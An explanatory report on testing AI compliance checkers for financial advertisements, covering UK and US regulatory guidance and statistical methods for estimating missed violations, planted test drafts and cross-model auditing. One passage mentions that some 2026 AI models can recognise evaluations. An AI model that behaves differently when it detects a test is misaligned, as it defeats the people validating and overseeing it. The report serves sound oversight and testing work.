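The FCA added that some rules clearly require human involvement. Its main example was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes individuals personally accountable for their areas of a firm's business. It also cited the general requirement for adequate systems and controls, and the rule on keeping records of promotions, which lets the person responsible for compliance oversight delegate the record-keeping to other employees.

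These examples show that people must be in charge, but they do not show how many promotions those people must read. A person can be accountable for a system that approves most drafts automatically, as long as the controls are adequate. The expertise requirement for approving promotions is stricter, because a firm with no one who understands crowdfunding could not meet it by buying an AI checker.

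The Consumer Duty also requires firms to monitor, after approval, whether customers understand the communication. A log of drafts that passed review would not show that a firm had done this.

A checker sold to British firms may also need to cover more than the FCA's rules. Those rules apply in every medium, but an advertisement on television or radio must also meet the UK Code of Broadcast Advertising, which has its own chapter on financial products. The DRCF response leaves it to the firm to find and follow all the rules that apply. A promotion that passes a check for use on a website may therefore need a second check before the firm broadcasts it.

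The advice was informal and specific to the facts one business supplied, so another firm can't rely on it as a legal defence. The two regulators also said they do not approve or endorse compliance software. A vendor can truthfully advertise that its product checks drafts against FCA rules, but not that the FCA has approved it.

American and British practice would move closer together if FINRA adopted its July proposal. American firms would have more freedom to design their own processes, as British firms do when they issue their own promotions, and would have to show that those processes were adequate.

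### Regulators' own checkers

Regulators are also short of reviewers. FINRA received about 177,000 required filings in the three years to the end of 2025 and is exploring how AI could make its reviews more efficient. Its average review time for material filed after use fell from 38 business days in 2023 to 15 in 2025, though FINRA does not attribute this to AI. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority already uses AI to find possible breaches online.

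A regulator could use a checker to decide which filings its staff read first. This would be fairly safe, because staff would still read the filings with missed violations, only later. If the regulator closed unflagged filings without reading them, it would have the same problem as a firm that reviews only flagged communications.

Britain's Online Safety Act also requires social media and search services to take measures against illegal content, including some illegal financial promotions. It places separate duties on certain larger services concerning fraudulent advertising. When Ofcom gave its advice in January 2025, those duties still needed secondary legislation and a code of practice before Ofcom could enforce them.

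When a regulator investigates an advertisement that an AI checker passed, it may examine the firm's procedures as well as the wording. Almazora reports that in 2024 the SEC fined five investment advisers for advertising hypothetical performance without adopting the required policies on who should see it. That case wasn't about AI, but FINRA could take similar action under its July proposal if a firm's supervisory procedures were not reasonably designed. Besides the checker's record of passing the advertisement, the firm would need to show which version passed it and what evidence the firm had at the time that this version could detect the violation.

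## How to find out what a checker misses

A low flag rate may mean that few of the generator's drafts break the rules or that the checker misses most of those that do. In the table, two invented firms each run 10,000 drafts through a checker that wrongly flags 5% of compliant drafts.

| | Careful generator, good checker | Careless generator, poor checker |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a violation | 100 | 1,000 |
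| Recall | 85% | 13% |
| Violations flagged | 85 | 130 |
| Compliant drafts flagged | 495 | 450 |
| All drafts flagged | 580 | 580 |
| Violations released | 15 | 870 |

The flag rate was 5.8% in both logs. Having people review the flags could make the comparison more misleading, because they would uphold 22% of them at the second firm and only 15% at the first. People have to judge some of the passed drafts too. Having another AI model reread those drafts isn't reliable on its own, because agreement between models can't reveal the errors they share.

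### Correcting the flag rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. The flag rate is made up of the violations that the checker catches and its false alarms. Solving for the share of drafts that contain a violation gives:

share with a violation = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

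The corrected violation rate is (5.8% − 5%) ÷ (85% − 5%), or 1%, for the first firm and (5.8% − 5%) ÷ (13% − 5%), or 10%, for the second. Each firm has to estimate its checker's recall and false-alarm rate from drafts that experts have labelled. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike some other methods, the correction stays unbiased when the share of violations differs between the labelled and live drafts. Their result doesn't cover live violations that are harder to recognise than the labelled ones.

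When violations are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the first firm's false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same flag rate would imply that 2.2% of drafts contain a violation. If it were 6%, the formula would give a negative number. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled compliant drafts.

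Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten examples of each kind, and then using the remaining labels where they most reduce the uncertainty. By their variance formula, the first firm should use only about 8 of 500 labels on violations. That is sensible for estimating how many drafts break a rule, but eight violations are too few to estimate recall precisely. A random sample of 500 drafts from the first firm would also contain too few, about five. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the number of examples of each kind in a random sample depends on how common that kind is.

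### Labelling a random sample of passed drafts

The most direct test is for experts to read a random sample of the drafts that the checker passed. If a share *x* of passed drafts contain a violation, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

*x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a firm's experts check 300 passed drafts and find no violations, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its passed drafts break a rule. The exact upper limit is 0.99%, and dividing three by the sample size gives almost the same answer.

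But 1% of passed drafts can be a large share of the violations. The first firm's checker passed 9,420 drafts, so it could have missed about 94 violations even if experts found none in a sample of 300. It caught 85, so its miss rate could be as high as 52%. To lower that limit to 10%, experts would have to read about 2,500 passed drafts without finding a violation. If the checker had actually missed 15, they would probably find about four.

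A sample is more informative when violations are common. In the earlier example with 1,000 violations and a recall of 85%, the checker passes 8,700 drafts, of which 150 break a rule. If experts checked a sample of 300 of these drafts and found five violations, the firm would estimate 145 misses and a miss rate of about 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 28%.

Sampling more heavily from risky drafts finds more violations but only slightly improves the estimate of how many the checker missed. Suppose that 1,420 of the passed drafts are high-risk and contain 90 of the 150 misses. Sampling 150 drafts from this group and 150 from the rest would find about 11 violations instead of five, which gives the firm more mistakes to learn from. But after weighting each group by its size, the standard error of the estimated total falls only from 65 to 61.

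The experts should not know the checker's verdicts, so the sample needs to include some drafts the checker flagged. They also need the product file, or they will miss the same omissions as a text-only checker.

The experts' mistakes matter most when violations are rare. If they wrongly mark 1% of compliant drafts as violations, then in a sample of 300 of the first firm's passed drafts they would report about three false violations and an average of 0.5 real ones. From that sample, the firm would estimate that the checker missed more than 100 violations, when it actually missed 15.

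An error rate of 1% may be optimistic. The three experts who labelled FinGuard's test set initially agreed on 86.9% of labels. If any two of them agreed that often, and they made errors independently and equally often, each was wrong about 7% of the time. Their material probably had more borderline cases than a typical day's advertisements, but a second expert should still confirm every violation the first finds.

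Dou and colleagues could discard the 30 pairs on which their experts never agreed, but a firm has to decide whether to publish a disputed draft. It can keep disputed drafts in the sample and calculate the miss rate twice, counting them once as violations and once as compliant.

### Planting known violations

If a firm has too few real violations to test its checker, staff can write drafts that each break a known rule, add them to the normal queue and count how many the checker passes. They also need a reliable way to remove these drafts before publication. If the checker passes 15 of 100, the estimated miss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 24%. With 60 misses out of 400, the interval narrows to about 12% to 19%.

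The result applies only to violations like the planted ones, and people who have to invent 100 violations will tend to write obvious ones. Suppose a checker catches 95% of obvious violations and 50% of subtle ones. If 90% of the planted violations are obvious, the measured miss rate will be 9.5%. If only 30% of the violations the generator produces are obvious, the real miss rate is 36.5%.

The best violations to plant are therefore those that experts, customers or regulators have already found in the firm's own drafts. Staff can vary the product and wording while keeping the underlying fault. They can also mix planted and natural violations and ask an expert to tell them apart. If the expert can do so easily, the planted ones are poor imitations. Some AI models released in 2026 can recognise evaluations, so staff should also submit planted drafts in the same format and through the same system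 as ordinary ones.

Having a model write the violations is cheaper but, as with Capital One's test drafts, the model may leave out kinds it doesn't recognise. This matters most if the model is from the same family as the generator. FinGuard's test has a similar limitation, because Qwen models wrote the questions and FinGuard is built on Qwen. The experts could correct the labels but couldn't add types of violation that Qwen hadn't written.

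Whether a model was meant to write a violation isn't a reliable label either. Dou and colleagues selected the test pairs so that about two thirds would be violations in each subcategory, but the experts judged that 95.5% of the data security questions and 59.3% of the foreign exchange questions broke a rule. Apparently, some of the questions Qwen wrote as compliant were violations, and some it wrote as violations were compliant. An expert should confirm that each planted violation breaks a rule before the firm counts the checker's approval of it as a miss.

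### Scores for each generator and rule

An average miss rate can hide a rule that the checker barely enforces. In this invented result, the overall miss rate is again 15%.

| Planted violation | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk warning | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Unsupported comparison with rivals | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| No date for the start of charges | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| All | 400 | 60 | 15% |

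A judge shares more errors with some models than with others, so Kim, Garg and colleagues advise measuring error rates against correct answers for every pairing of model and judge. A firm that replaces its generator therefore needs to score its checker again, even if the checker hasn't changed. Part of the new score should come from mistakes the new generator makes itself, because violations that staff plant in its drafts won't show which errors the generator and checker share.

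Testing every combination of generator and rule thoroughly takes many drafts. With three generators and 36 rules, the number in Erste Bank's checker, there are 108 combinations, which would need 10,800 planted drafts at 100 each. With only ten drafts each, a combination with no misses could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%. And if the true rate were 15% for every combination, about five would show four or more misses by chance. It would be better to start with the rules whose breach would harm customers most, combine similar rules, and retest any surprising result on new drafts.

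### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two people who review the same drafts independently can estimate how many violations neither of them found. Suppose one finds 850, the other finds 800, and 680 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 80% of the first reviewer's violations. If that reviewer also found 80% of all violations, the total must be 800 ÷ 0.8, or 1,000. The general formula is:

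estimated total = first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count ÷ number on both lists

Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of those they catch again. Here the two reviewers together found 970 different violations out of an estimated total of about 1,000, so they both missed about 30.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same violations. Suppose there are 1,000 violations and the reviewers find as many as before, but their misses have a correlation of 0.3. About 723 violations will then be on both lists, and the estimated total falls to 940. The firm would conclude that both reviewers missed 14 violations, when they had missed 73. Another 100 violations that neither reviewer could recognise would not change the counts or the estimate.

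Two AI checkers are a particularly bad choice for this method. If each misses 15% of 1,000 violations and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, about 74 violations will be missed by both, but the formula will estimate only about 8. The misses of an AI checker and a person are likely to be less correlated. If one reviewer looks mainly at legal wording and the other at figures, few violations will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also raise the estimate, so someone has to confirm the violations on each list first.

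### When the model or the rule changes

These scores apply to one version of the checker, and a vendor may replace the underlying model without renaming the product. A firm can keep a fixed set of labelled drafts and rerun the checker on them after every change to a model, prompt or rule, and at regular intervals in case the vendor doesn't announce a change. Monitoring the flag rate isn't enough. If the first firm's recall fell from 85% to 50%, its flag rate would drop only from 5.8% to 5.45%, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two batches of 10,000 drafts.

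Labels can also go out of date. If a test set was labeled before the change on projections that FINRA (2026) filed with the SEC, it would count every targeted return as a violation, and a checker that still applied the old rule would get a perfect score on those drafts. Almazora reports a securities lawyer's warning that the rules for broker-dealers and investment advisers still aren't identical. A company that is both can't simply use the same labels for both roles.

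### Making the checks less alike

Once a firm has found what its checker misses, it can add a second check that is less likely to miss the same things. Ordinary code is the obvious choice for exact requirements, such as a calculated return or a prescribed warning, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. On the telemarketing rule, code made a small model about as accurate as GPT-5.

Good experimental evidence also supports using separate source data. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, giving the second verifier an independent source prevented far more joint errors than changing its model did. Chen's results also suggest that changing the model alone does little, since errors were almost as strongly correlated between model families as within them.

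A second model could instead audit the first one's reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models* with multiple-choice questions on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. They added a misleading cue to each question, such as a claim that leading experts recommend a particular answer. Qwen2.5-72B wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. The auditor then read the question, reasoning and answer, and made the final choice. Its instructions didn't mention that the cue might be misleading. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the five auditors from other model families.

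| Misleading cue | No audit | GPT-4o as auditor | GLM-5 as auditor | Kimi-K2.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people chose this answer | 83.0% | 88.7% | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Experts recommend this answer | 66.5% | 82.8% | 71.5% | 50.0% |
| Irrelevant remark | 95.5% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 80.5% |
| The user prefers this answer | 65.5% | 64.0% | 89.0% | 71.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to misleading cues doesn't predict how well it audits another model. Auditing by GPT-4o was much better than no audit when the cue cited experts, but slightly worse when it gave the user's opinion. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the first group of questions correctly when working alone, but as an auditor it did far more harm than good, so it must have overturned many of Qwen's correct answers. A compliance checker could meet similar cues, such as a marketer's note that the legal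 department approved the same wording last year.

They then used half of the questions to choose the best auditor for each type of cue, and tested the choices on the other half. Average accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no audit. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Choosing the auditor also required knowing the type of cue in advance, which a compliance department usually wouldn't know.

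Kimi-K2.5 did equally well working alone, averaging 88.6% across the four cues on the full set of questions. On a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, GPT-4o's audit raised accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, but GPT-4o alone scored 58.5%. Wang and colleagues designed the audit for organisations that can't replace their first model, but a firm that can may do better with a stronger checker. If the firm wants two opinions, the second model should probably judge the draft before seeing the first model's reasoning.

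The study also can't show how much the auditor's model family matters, because the first model in its only same-family chain was much weaker than in the other chains. In that chain, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered first and the 72-billion-parameter one audited. Wang and colleagues didn't test legal text, and most of their models are now old. The evidence is stronger for exact code and independent data than for cross-model auditing, although none of these experiments used financial promotions.

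### Banks' model-risk guidance

Banks already have a discipline, called model risk management, for testing models whose errors could cost them money. The main American guidance on it is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces SR 11-7 from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

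A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance's definition of a model also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore does not cover word lists or AI judges, but it probably covers a conventional trained classifier. FinGuard's status is less clear, because its developers built it from a generative model but use it only to classify text.

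The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, but regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. Under the footnote, banks should also use their general risk management to decide on controls for the excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell therefore advises that generative AI is not exempt from supervision, and notes that the regulators planned to request information on how banks use it.

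A bank could still apply the same principles to a compliance checker voluntarily.

| Principle in SR 26-2 | Possible use for a checker |
|---|---|
| Validate a model before first use, or limit its use until then | Let the checker make suggestions only, until experts have measured its misses |
| Compare its output with real outcomes | Have experts label a sample of passed drafts |
| Monitor it as products, clients and data change | Rerun the labelled drafts and plant new violations |
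| Consider risks that several models share | Test the checker on the generator's own mistakes |
| Validate vendors' models, even without their code or data | Run the firm's own test instead of accepting the vendor's score |

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and authority to get a model changed. In a compliance department, such a person should be able to withdraw the checker even if the marketing team depends on its speed. The guidance gives more weight to how rigorous a validation is than to how the bank is organised, so a separate testing team would not be enough if it tested the checker only on obvious violations.

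The OCC has since addressed generative AI directly in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that announced a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure, the system's freedom to act and the degree of human oversight, rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, a checker whose approval publishes an advertisement needs stricter testing than one that only suggests edits.

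Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework imposes no new requirements on banks but describes some model-risk principles as potentially "instructive" for generative AI. Under the framework, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. For a checker, such an event might be an advertisement that hides the risk of losing all the money invested. A random sample of 300 drafts that the checker passed would rarely contain one, so a bank would have to deliberately add some to the drafts it checks to find out whether the checker catches them.
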